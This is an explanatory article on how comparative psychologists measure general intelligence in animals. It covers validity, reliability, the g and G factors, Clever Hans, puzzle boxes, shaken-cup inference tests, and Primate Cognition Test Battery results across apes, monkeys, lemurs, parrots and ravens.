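# Measuring general intelligence across species: from single-skill tasks to flexible tests

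## What does it mean to measure general intelligence in an animal?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have studied it in humans for more than a century. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have looked for it in apes, monkeys, mice, dogs and birds. They have mostly given the animals small problems, such as finding hidden food, and counted their successes.

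*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes intelligence in animals as the ability to gain knowledge from the physical or social world, to use it in familiar and new settings, and to solve new problems. Flexibility distinguishes intelligent behaviour from behaviour that only looks intelligent. For example, a digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside, which seems sensible, but the routine is inflexible. If something interrupts the wasp at any point, it has to start again from the beginning.

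### From a score to an ability

A task is one standardised problem with a fixed procedure and a scoring rule. A common example is the cylinder task. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reports that the task appeared, in its original or a modified form, in 31.3% of the papers reviewed. The animal usually first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, so the food is visible through the wall. The animal scores a point if it goes round to an open end to get the food instead of reaching straight for it and hitting the wall.

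Experimenters use the tube only as a way to study inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive or previously learned action in order to reach a better goal. Inhibitory control is the construct here, meaning the unobserved ability behind the score. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparative psychometrics* that nobody can measure a cognitive ability directly. Researchers have to infer it from how performance varies.

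Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. In a test of inhibitory control, a very hungry animal may lunge at a transparent tube, while one that has lived behind glass may already know about transparent walls. Hunger and experience can therefore affect scores even when inhibitory control does not differ. Völter and colleagues recommend comparing several tasks. Scores should correlate between tasks that test the same construct with different apparatus, and much less between tasks that test different constructs. Researchers can also learn from an animal's mistakes. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under cup A and then watches the experimenter hide it under cup B. If it searches under A, it may have failed to suppress the old habit, or it may not have been paying attention. Adding a third cup that never holds food helps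 distinguish these explanations, because an inattentive animal should sometimes choose that cup too.

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between subjects rather than measurement error. Researchers usually estimate it by testing the same animals again. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 great apes of four species, in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable characteristics of the individual ape predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group-level variables. By contrast, *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes marmosets that did worse on the easiest version of a memory task when they repeated it after the harder versions, perhaps because their motivation had dropped.

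Low reliability also makes tasks look less related than they are. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* that low correlations between animal tasks may come from imprecise measurement rather than separate abilities. High reliability does not guarantee validity. A marmoset that is inattentive every week will get much the same poor score every week, and that score will be a poor measure of its memory. Developers of human tests regularly check both reliability and validity, but Schubiger and colleagues found that such checks were largely missing for animals.

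A test battery is a set of tasks that the same subjects take, so that researchers can combine or compare the scores. The Primate Cognition Test Battery, for instance, has 16 tasks, including remembering where food is, using a tool and following someone's gaze. Its designers gave it to chimpanzees, orangutans and young children.

Batteries of tasks matter because a single task cannot show how widely an ability applies. A domain-specific ability helps with one kind of problem, while a domain-general ability helps with many. Birds that store food, for example, can have an excellent memory for places without being better at anything else. Researchers often class flexible learning as domain-general and test it with reversal learning, in which an animal learns that one of two objects brings food and must switch when the experimenter rewards the other object instead. *Rethinking raptors*, a review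 of research on the birds of prey called caracaras, reports that chimango caracaras do about as well on such tasks as parrots and corvids, the crow family. Because this result covers only reversal learning, researchers would have to find the same birds using the ability on other kinds of problem to show that it is domain-general.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Researchers use "general intelligence" for three different things, and much of the disagreement about animals comes from sliding between them.

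One is a correlation among individuals of the same species. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and numerical ones, and the statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations has the name g. In its simplest form the model is

x = λg + e

where x is an individual's standardised score on a task, g is that individual's position on the common factor, λ is the task's loading (how strongly the task depends on the factor) and e is everything else. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. In humans g typically explains around 40% of the variation in test performance. Studies of mice have repeatedly reported a comparable factor, while the results from apes are mixed.

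In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) argue that g describes how individuals differ, and that treating it as a problem-solving organ inside each head is a category mistake. They compare g to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may explain differences in health, athletic ability and survival, but birth weight is not a mechanism at work inside anyone. They also quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who observed that nobody could have discovered g by studying one person, although one could in principle study intelligence that way.

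G, with a capital letter, is calculated in the same way as g, but from the average scores of species or genera instead of individual scores. A strong G means that species that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so their ranking stays roughly the same across tasks. Comparisons of primates have produced such rankings, with great apes near the top. Intelligence may not be the cause, because, as Völter and colleagues note, species may differ in motivation, which would raise or lower their scores on many tasks together. Locurto (2017), in *G and g*, objects to the search for G on similar grounds, because species respond differently to features of the test situation, such as the reward or the apparatus, that affect scores but aren't part of the ability.

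The last meaning, from the opening definition, is the ability to reach goals or learn skills in unfamiliar situations. Burkart and colleagues reserve the term "general intelligence" for this broad ability and call what g estimates "psychometric intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper about evaluating artificial intelligence, similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks "not known in advance", the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Unlike g and G, intelligence in this sense is something a single animal could have even with no other animal to compare it with.

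A hypothetical example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose researchers test four birds from each of three species on three listed tasks, scoring each task from 0 to 10. They then give the birds a set of problems that neither the birds nor their ancestors have faced.

| Species | Scores of the four birds on each listed task | Species average on each listed task | Species average on the unfamiliar problems |
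|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Blues | 1, 2, 3, 4, with the birds always in the same order | 2.5 | 1 |
| Greys | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

The reds solve new problems as well as old ones, but they show no g because all four birds have the same score, which leaves no variation from which to compute a correlation. For the same reason, the tasks have no reliability among reds, even if every score is exact. Among the blues, the correlation between any two tasks is perfect and g explains all the variation in scores, yet the blues can hardly do anything new. The species rank in the same order on every task, with the greys first, so the greys score highest on G. But they owe their scores to three separate inherited routines, one for each listed task, and have no other way to solve a problem when it changes.

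Data from real animals are less tidy, but scores with almost no spread do occur. According to Völter and colleagues, great apes perform at or close to the maximum on the cylinder task. The task is then too easy to distinguish one ape from another, so its lack of correlation with other tasks is not evidence that apes lack general intelligence.

In people, the meanings do seem to go together. Human g correlates with working memory, school achievement and job performance, so psychologists generally accept it as an estimate of the broad ability. Burkart and colleagues think the evidence from mice and primates supports the same conclusion, but they want independent support. They propose testing, among other things, whether animals with high g are also better at applying a solution from one domain to another. At the time of their review, nobody had done this with rodents or primates. Scott-Phillips,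 Barton and colleagues (2017) replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that it supports no conclusions about how cognition works or evolved. They are right that the correlations alone cannot settle the question, but their objection does not rule out the different kind of evidence that a successful transfer experiment would add.

### Why human IQ tests do not transfer

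Language makes it hard to adapt human intelligence tests for other animals. The psychologist Howard Gardner, in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, writes that language-based tests are the most natural way to assess human intelligence, but researchers cannot use them with other animals. They can compare species only by leaving out what many people regard as the essence of human intellect.

Removing the words from a test does not solve the problem, because the test-taker still needs instructions. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test made of abstract patterns, a person chooses the piece that completes the design. The items contain no words, but somebody still has to explain the task. With animals, as The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who’s the smartest?* explains, experimenters do this through rewards and penalties. This changes the test, because a monkey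 that fails may be unable to see the pattern or may never have worked out that the pattern mattered.

An IQ score also depends on norms, because it gives a person's position within a human reference group. On the common scale it equals 100 + 15(x − μ)/σ, where x is the person's raw score, μ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the human average, which has no obvious meaning for a crow. Researchers could build a separate scale for crows, but the average crow would then score 100, just like the average human, so the scores couldn't be used to compare crows with people. The formula is undefined for the invented reds because their σ is zero.

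Human norms also shape the choice of questions. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out that test developers usually remove items that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, because such items do not separate one person from another. The remaining items cover the range of difficulty over which humans differ. Members of another species may differ over a different range, and their abilities may also group differently. After the 2026 study of great apes, Bohn said that the team had not found the clusters of abilities they expected "from a human perspective". He told Discover Wildlife, in *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* (2026), that researchers have no assessment tools built specifically for the different aspects of great ape cognition.

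### What a fixed list leaves out

Animal researchers have therefore built their own tasks, which do not require language or spoken instructions. A deeper difficulty is that a fixed list of tasks samples skills researchers already know how to test, whereas general intelligence in the broad sense also involves handling tasks outside the list.

Adding tasks to the battery is not enough, because a fourth inherited routine would let the invented greys pass a fourth task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes the same point about artificial systems. With unlimited built-in knowledge or experience, a system can reach high skill at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly. In animals, evolution provides the built-in part and each individual's history provides the experience. Burkart and colleagues report that chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible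 tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. The same stick problem is therefore familiar to one chimpanzee and new to another, and the score alone does not show whether the problem was new to the animal.

A list of tasks can still be useful. Every measurement uses a sample, and if scores on very different tasks correlate strongly, they can reasonably be expected to predict scores on tasks that weren't tested. How well they do so depends on how varied the list is. The animal studies of the 1930s and 1940s relied mostly on mazes, and an animal that does well in several mazes may simply be good at finding its way. Researchers cannot remove this doubt by choosing tasks at random, because nobody has a complete list of the problems an animal might face. Correlations also predict only how animals will rank against each other. Among the blues, they might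 correctly identify the bird that will do best on an unfamiliar problem, but that bird might still fail to solve it.

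## Why do most animal tests examine one skill at a time?

Broad displays of animal cleverness have fooled observers, and the best-known case is a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, the Berlin mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, trained him for four years before showing him to the public. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read, tell the time, identify composers and know the calendar, and he performed for strangers as well as for von Osten. *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited* (Samhita and Gross, 2013) recounts that the German board of education set up a commission in 1904, which found no hoax.

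In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he worked out what was happening. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that fatigue could not explain the horse's failures. Hans correctly tapped out the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

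Pfungst then looked for the signal. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst could also give these signals on purpose. He once asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

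One unnoticed cue had let Hans succeed at arithmetic, reading and music. If these tasks had been scored as a test battery, he would have done well on all of them and seemed to have general intelligence. Pfungst exposed the mistake by changing one condition at a time within each task. Adding more tasks given in the same way would not have exposed it.

Researchers still run into the problem. Samhita and Gross describe experiments suggesting that elephants judge quantities differently from other animals, whose accuracy depends on the ratio between the two amounts. When other researchers repeated the work without the experimenter or the elephant's keeper knowing where the food was, the elephants' accuracy depended on the ratio too. Andrews (2020) writes in *How to Study Animal Minds* that training in comparative psychology especially emphasizes avoiding bias, and even avoiding warm relationships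 with the animals.

### Puzzle boxes and Morgan's canon

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike called for controlled experiments in an 1898 monograph, a few years before Hans became famous. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) complains that most evidence about animal minds came from anecdotes, and that people tell anecdotes about successes. They report the dog that finds its way home from another town, not the many that get lost. The anecdotes also described single animals with unknown histories, under conditions that nobody could repeat.

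Thorndike put a hungry cat in a box, left food outside and timed its escape. Depending on the box, the door opened when the cat pulled a loop, pressed a lever or turned a button. In the first box, cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, 30 on its second, 90 on its third and 7 on its twenty-fourth. Thorndike argued that the cats hit on the right movement by accident while scrambling about, and that success gradually made them more likely to repeat it. To support this, he opened another box whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. Cats learned to do that too, although there was no mechanism for them to understand.

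Anyone with a watch could repeat the measurement, and Thorndike invited owners of supposedly brilliant pets to compare their animals with his cats. But the boxes limited what a cat could show. In one box, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, out of sight, so even a very insightful cat could not have seen how the loop worked.

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, made this kind of caution into a rule known as Morgan's canon, which holds that researchers should not attribute an action to a higher mental process if they can fairly explain it by a lower one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan’s Canon* includes his example of a dog that lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and eventually learned to open the gate that way. A visitor who saw the dog only after it had learned to do this might well have thought it understood latches.

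Philosophers disagree about what justifies the canon. Critics say that if "lower" simply means "simpler", the canon is an unreliable guide to the truth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes a different reading, on which the canon protects against people's habit of seeing human-like minds everywhere. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, notes that it keeps a significant hold on the field despite many critiques. A rule that always favours the lower explanation will sometimes miss abilities that animals really have. In practice, though, it gives experimenters the clear task of listing the simpler ways an animal could succeed and ruling them out. This is manageable when the animal chooses between two cups, but much harder when it can solve an open-ended problem in a dozen ways.

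### One modern task in detail

Josep Call's shaken-cup test, from *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004), shows how much work goes into testing a single inference. An ape faces two opaque cups, one of which contains food, and the experimenter shakes one of them. If the cup rattles, the food is inside. If it makes no sound, the food must be in the other cup, and the ape has to choose that cup without having seen or heard food there. Psychologists call this reasoning inference by exclusion. An ape that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

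Call tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. As a group, they chose the cup with the food when the experimenter shook only the empty one. They could have done this without any inference if they liked noisy cups, disliked cups that moved silently or had learned during the experiment what the noise meant. Call's control tests counted against all these explanations.

A later version with six African grey parrots used such controls to address simpler explanations (Schloegl, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012, *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone*).

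| Simpler explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bird smells the food or reads the experimenter | The experimenter lifts both cups without shaking either | Birds chose at chance |
| The bird learns from rewards during the test | Researchers examine first trials and compare sessions | Nearly all birds were right on the first silent-cup trial, and scores did not rise across sessions |
| The bird avoids any cup that is shaken silently | The experimenter shakes one empty cup and rotates another | Birds showed no preference |
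| The bird goes towards a rattling noise | A hidden speaker plays the noise beside a cup that nobody shakes | Birds showed no preference |

These checks took up most of the testing. In the first experiment, just three of the twelve test trials in each session involved shaking only the empty cup. That experiment required 144 test trials per bird. The rotation control added 48, and the speaker experiment added another 192.

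The controls also narrowed the finding. The parrots succeeded when the experimenter shook the cups from side to side but not when she shook them up and down, perhaps because up-and-down movement resembles parrots' own head-bobbing. The later experiments therefore used only side-to-side shaking. The difference helped rule out a Clever Hans effect, since a bird following the experimenter's cues should have succeeded with both movements. After the rotation control, in which neither cup held food, the parrots as a group no longer used silence reliably. Schloegl and colleagues point out that silence in one cup indicates food in the other only if one of them always contains food, and the control had given the birds reason to doubt that.

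Schloegl and colleagues could not entirely rule out that the birds learned a rule combining shaking and noise within their first trial. An animal might also recognise the silent cup as empty and avoid it, without concluding that the other cup contains food. Avoidance and inference lead to the same choice when there are two cups, but a third cup can distinguish them because avoiding one empty cup still leaves two to choose from. Eighteen years after the original test, Call (2022), in *The “avoid the empty cup” hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses*, rejected the avoidance explanation for apes based on two three-cup tasks.

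### Questions about particular abilities

Researchers also test one skill at a time because they often want to know about one particular skill. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) write in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that one of the field's most enduring questions is which cognitive skills humans share with other animals. In practice, researchers divide this into many questions about whether a given species has a given ability, such as whether ravens can plan or whether apes understand pointing. Each question calls for a task aimed at one ability.

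How well a species performs depends heavily on which ability researchers test. Apes are generally poor at using a human's pointing gesture to find hidden food unless they have had intense experience with people. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues find this unsurprising, because wild apes compete for food and have little reason to tell each other where it is. They favour an ecological approach, which tests skills that matter in an animal's natural life. Some supporters of this approach doubt that there is any single "cognition" to measure.

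An ecological approach can produce sharper predictions, but they still tend to concern particular skills. In *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, Bräuer, Kaminski and colleagues expected dogs to excel at using human signals, such as pointing, and chimpanzees and bonobos at using physical cues, such as the noise from a shaken cup. Schloegl and colleagues report that dogs relied on noise even when it came from a mobile phone ringing in a cup that nobody had shaken, and that they failed to use silence as a clue. The phone trial was meant to distinguish using sound to find food from understanding why the food makes a sound.

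Evolutionary biologists also measure abilities separately to learn which ones help animals survive. Mountain chickadees, for example, hide food and depend on finding it again in winter. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that chickadees with better spatial memory are more likely to survive the winter. A score for general problem-solving would have been less useful because it mixes cognitive abilities with other traits. If birds with high scores survived, researchers would not know whether memory or another trait, such as persistence, had helped them.

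### Training, food and novelty

Animals usually need training before a test can begin. Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, wanted to see whether pigeons could solve new puzzles in a touchscreen game. Before the researchers could present those puzzles, the birds had to learn to steer a character to a target and around barriers. In another training phase, they learned to use portals that moved the character across the screen. Researchers who have put that much effort into one apparatus have good reason to keep using it.

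Food rewards also limit testing, because they work only while the animal wants the food. Thorndike kept his cats in what he called "practically utter hunger". Schloegl and colleagues used walnuts, a treat the parrots did not regularly get otherwise, and let the birds leave whenever they liked. During the speaker experiment, three of the six birds each left twice. Accuracy also fell slightly towards the end of sessions, even though each session had only two warm-up trials and twelve test trials.

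Many species are also hard to get access to. The parrots lived in a rescue centre, and researchers could not easily get more of them. Sol and colleagues describe batteries of tests as slow, complicated and expensive, which helps explain why samples are often small. Automation is making large studies easier. Feeders that recognise birds by radio tags, for instance, can test wild birds with little human help. So far they mostly suit tasks that a machine can present repeatedly and score, such as learning which signal leads to food.

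Researchers normally give an animal many trials to reduce the influence of luck, but this is especially hard to do when testing general intelligence, because a problem is new to the animal only on the first trial. Six parrots therefore provide only six first attempts at the silent cup. If all six were guessing, at least five would be right about 11% of the time. The order of trials can also distort a first attempt. The parrots did relatively poorly on their first trial with only the food cup shaken, and the researchers thought this might be because it came straight after two trials with only the empty cup shaken.

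A different problem is not entirely new to an animal that has already solved others. Thorndike found that cats which had escaped from several boxes were more inclined to claw at loose objects and less inclined to squeeze through gaps, so they learned similar boxes faster. He also thought they had learned to pay more attention to what they were doing. This carry-over is interesting to researchers studying flexibility, but it complicates comparisons between animals, because performance on a tenth problem depends partly on what each animal learned from the first nine. Giving a fixed task to animals with no experience of it avoids much of this problem.

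### What narrow tasks can and cannot show

Narrow tasks are good for identifying mechanisms, a central aim of the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. In a follow-up to the shaken-cup work, *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), Call found signs that older apes were better at inference, independently of their memory ability. He could not have separated the two abilities using a single problem-solving score.

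Single-skill tests also let other laboratories check a result. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from research on human infants, who, like animals, cannot follow verbal instructions. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they nearly always reached for the helper. Critics later noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the other puppet. The original lead author responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. These checks required a procedure specific enough for other researchers to copy, alter and argue about.

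The same features make narrow tasks weak evidence of generality. Controls restrict what the animal can do so that each choice has few possible explanations. General intelligence, in the broad sense, includes finding solutions the experimenter did not think of, and a choice between two cups leaves almost no room for such solutions. A parrot that passes every control has shown that it can use silence to find food under those conditions. It remains unknown whether the parrot would use exclusion to find a missing companion or to choose between two unfamiliar tools.

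A narrow task can also miss an ability that its designer did not set out to measure. Hans scored almost nothing for arithmetic when the questioner did not know the answer. But he had learned to respond to head movements so slight that people who watched Pfungst work with the horse never noticed them, and he could do this with questioners he had never met.

Sol and colleagues accept that tests of specific traits are the best tools for studying how those traits evolve, but also argue that a primary function of cognition is flexible decision-making across many situations, including new ones. Researchers usually try to measure this flexibility by combining scores from a battery of narrow tasks.

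## What do the existing test batteries contain, and what have they found?

Schubiger and colleagues call the Primate Cognition Test Battery the most comprehensive battery available for nonhuman primates. Its designers wanted to know what separates human minds from those of other apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, bigger brains make people better at every kind of thinking, from memory to planning. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special social skills for learning from the people around them, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set adults apart from other apes.

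These hypotheses make different predictions about small children. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by similar margins on physical and social problems. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children at some age before schooling should only match apes on physical problems but be well ahead on social ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of them had taken the tests before.

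### Sixteen tasks in six scales

The battery has ten physical and six social tasks, which take each subject three to five hours in total. In most of them, an experimenter sits at a table facing the subject through a window or mesh. Often the experimenter hides a reward under one of two or three cups and lets the subject choose. The noise task, for example, is a version of the shaken-cup test. In the social tasks, the experimenter's behaviour is part of the problem the subject has to solve.

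The researchers grouped the tasks into six scales. The last is named after theory of mind, the understanding of what others see, want or know.

| Scale | Example of a task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Keep track of a reward when the cups swap places | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | Use a stick to rake in a reward | 65% | 66% | 55% |
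| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated way of getting a reward out of a tube | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | Find a reward by following a pointing hand | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | Work out which cup the experimenter is trying to open | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% on the physical scales, and orangutans 59%. On the social scales, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural intelligence hypothesis and did not support the general intelligence hypothesis.

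Children and chimpanzees had equal physical scores because large differences on individual tasks cancelled out. Children did much better on the noise task (85% against 61% for chimpanzees), while chimpanzees did much better at raking in a reward with a stick (74% against 23%). The stick task had only one trial, but each scale score is a simple average of its task scores. That one trial therefore counted as much as all 15 trials of another task, in which subjects chose between working and useless tools. Without the stick task, the children's causality score would rise to 80% and the chimpanzees' would fall to 63%, which would put children about five points ahead on the physical scales overall.

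The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning scale, a single task with three trials that makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees would fall from 38 points to 20. Children would still be further ahead on social problems than on physical ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts, but by a smaller margin.

Guessing makes the two sets of scores harder to compare. Suppose a subject knows the answer on a proportion k of trials and guesses on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the expected score is

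s = k + c(1 − k), so k = (s − c)/(1 − c)

On the two-cup noise task, the probability of guessing correctly, c, is 0.5. The children's score of 85% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer on 70% of trials, and the chimpanzees' 61% to knowing it on 22%, so a 24-point gap in scores corresponds to a 48-point gap in knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues report that subjects could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones, so guessing shrinks the differences in scores more often on physical tasks. They caution that the absolute scores are not especially meaningful for this reason.

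Children beat the apes on all three causality tasks that did not involve handling a tool. The researchers therefore offer another interpretation, that humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts and wishes that cause other people's behaviour. This ability would be broader than a social skill, although they think it may have evolved first for understanding other people.

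### Monkeys and lemurs

If larger brains bring more general intelligence, apes should outperform monkeys across the battery. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012). They scaled the equipment to the animals' size, doubled the number of trials in the choice tasks and added some controls. In one task, the experimenter moved a reward inside a small cup and left it under one of three larger cups. In the control version, she also touched the other cups, so a monkey could not succeed just by choosing the last one she had touched.

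The chimpanzees scored higher than the macaques on the space and causality scales, but higher than the baboons only on causality. In one causality task, no monkey used a stick to get food. When the researchers left that task out, the differences on the causality scale disappeared. The macaques scored higher than both ape species on the theory of mind scale.

In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) followed the same procedure with 13 ruffed lemurs, up to 27 ring-tailed lemurs and up to 15 gray mouse lemurs, which needed cups only three centimetres high. The lemurs generally did worse than the apes in the physical domain, most clearly on the space scale. In the social domain as a whole, the seven nonhuman species did not differ significantly, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's.

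The scores on individual tasks are stranger than these summaries suggest:

| Species | Cups swap places | Larger amount | Stick tool | Following gaze | Experimenter's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 57% | 71% | 23% | 45% | 85% |
| Chimpanzees | 70% | 66% | 74% | 22% | 59% |
| Orangutans | 47% | 64% | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| Olive baboons | 73% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 82% |
| Long-tailed macaques | 39% | 70% | 0% | 57% | 62% |
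| Ruffed lemurs | 40% | 62% | 0% | 24% | 79% |
| Ring-tailed lemurs | 42% | 60% | 4% | 30% | 84% |
| Mouse lemurs | 41% | 66% | 0% | 11% | 71% |

Mouse lemurs chose the larger amount as often as chimpanzees did. Ring-tailed lemurs almost matched children on the intentions task and scored 25 points higher than chimpanzees. In this task, the experimenter reaches for one of two cups but fails to get the reward. Both Schmitt and colleagues and Fichtel and colleagues suggest that an animal could succeed by going to the place where it saw the hand, so the result does not establish that lemurs understand human intentions better than apes do. Fichtel and colleagues, who tested the lemurs, still found it puzzling that the apes did not use this shortcut.

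Similar scores may mean that primates share many basic abilities, or that the tasks are poor at detecting differences. Schmitt and colleagues note that the social tasks come mainly from research on how specifically human skills develop in children, so they may be too hard for both monkeys and apes to reveal differences between them. Some physical tasks may be too easy. Fichtel and colleagues have the same worry about the quantity and causality scales, partly because fish and insects have shown similar basic number skills. The space scale did separate species. Chimpanzees did better than macaques and all three lemur species, and baboons did better than the lemurs.

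### Parrots and ravens

The battery's limits became more obvious when researchers gave it to parrots. Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, tested four species and report that they performed at chance levels throughout. Yet the parrots were significantly worse than the previously tested primates on only one scale. If apes do not reliably do better than guessing on a scale, it is a poor measure of how intelligent either apes or parrots are. On the intentions task, for example, chimpanzees scored 59%, while guessing would give 50%, and a small sample could easily miss that difference.

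Krasheninnikova and colleagues could not tell whether the parrots lacked the abilities or the tasks did not suit them. The stick task gives some reason to suspect the tasks, because macaws that ignored the stick mostly succeeded in another experiment where they had to drop a stone onto a platform to release food.

Ravens did much better. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight hand-raised birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, although one bird dropped out during the second round. The ravens chose by pointing or pecking with their beaks. Pika and colleagues omitted the stick task, which left 15 tasks. The birds' average performance changed little between 4 and 16 months.

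The title's claim that ravens parallel great apes is broader than the results. In the main comparison, ravens did worse than chimpanzees and orangutans on space and slightly worse on causality and communication. They did about as well on quantities and theory of mind. A separate analysis of social learning, gaze following and one communication task found no significant difference between the species. But apes did poorly on some of these tasks. Chimpanzees succeeded in only 10% of social learning trials, so matching them doesn't show that ravens are good at social learning.

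With only eight ravens, the study could have missed even sizeable differences. For causality, the 95% confidence interval ranges from chimpanzees having about 10% lower odds of success than ravens to having about two and a half times the ravens' odds. The ravens were also four pairs of siblings, so they varied less than unrelated birds would have. The claim that the ravens' standing varied from scale to scale rests on a result with p = 0.059, which the researchers call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also left out the stick task, on which chimpanzees had their clearest advantage over the other primates.

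Pika and colleagues say that the results may not apply to ravens in general, and that similar behaviour may come from different mental processes. The data support the narrower conclusion that a few hand-raised ravens scored in the same range as apes on many of the shared tasks. This is still notable because the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago.

### When is it still the same test?

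Pika and colleagues suggest that upbringing may help explain why their ravens did better than the parrots. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. The parrots' ten experimenters were familiar to them but had not raised them, and four unfamiliar assistants helped. Because the birds differed both in species and in their relationships with the experimenters, nobody can tell from these studies how much each difference contributed.

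Some changes to the battery make comparisons fairer, such as giving mouse lemurs smaller cups and letting ravens choose with their beaks. Doubling the trials makes scores more precise but gives animals more chances to learn. Schmitt and colleagues and Fichtel and colleagues both checked for such learning and found none. Leaving out a task is more serious because it changes what the scale score means. For example, the causality score partly measures skill with the hands only if the stick task is included.

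A battery can keep its name while its tasks change substantially. For example, *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* describes a modified version for 119 free-ranging Japanese macaques. It has eight tasks that researchers could run outdoors with portable equipment, including two inhibitory control tasks that were not among the original 16. This version is useful for comparing the macaques with one another, but their overall scores are not comparable with those of the chimpanzees tested in 2007.

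### Batteries built from learning tasks

Many other batteries compare individuals within a single species. One aim, as *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence* (2020) explains, is to find out whether animal cognition has a structure similar to that of human cognition. Researchers look at whether the same individuals do well on different tasks, so these batteries do not need to suit several species.

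Rodent batteries consist largely of learning tasks. *Clever creatures* (Robson, 2021) describes one in which the animals learned that a sound predicted an electric shock, learned which of three scented cups held food they could reach, and found their way through different kinds of mazes. Researchers measured how quickly each animal learned. The primate battery mostly measures what an animal does in its first few trials. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that continuing the trials until each animal reaches a set standard, such as 80% correct, would reveal differences in learning that the primate battery misses.

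Batteries for wild birds have a similar emphasis. Australian magpies and New Zealand robins, for example, learned which colour marked hidden food, then had to learn the opposite when the colours were switched (reversal learning). Their batteries also tested spatial memory and the ability to reach around a transparent barrier, but didn't include social tasks like those in the primate battery.

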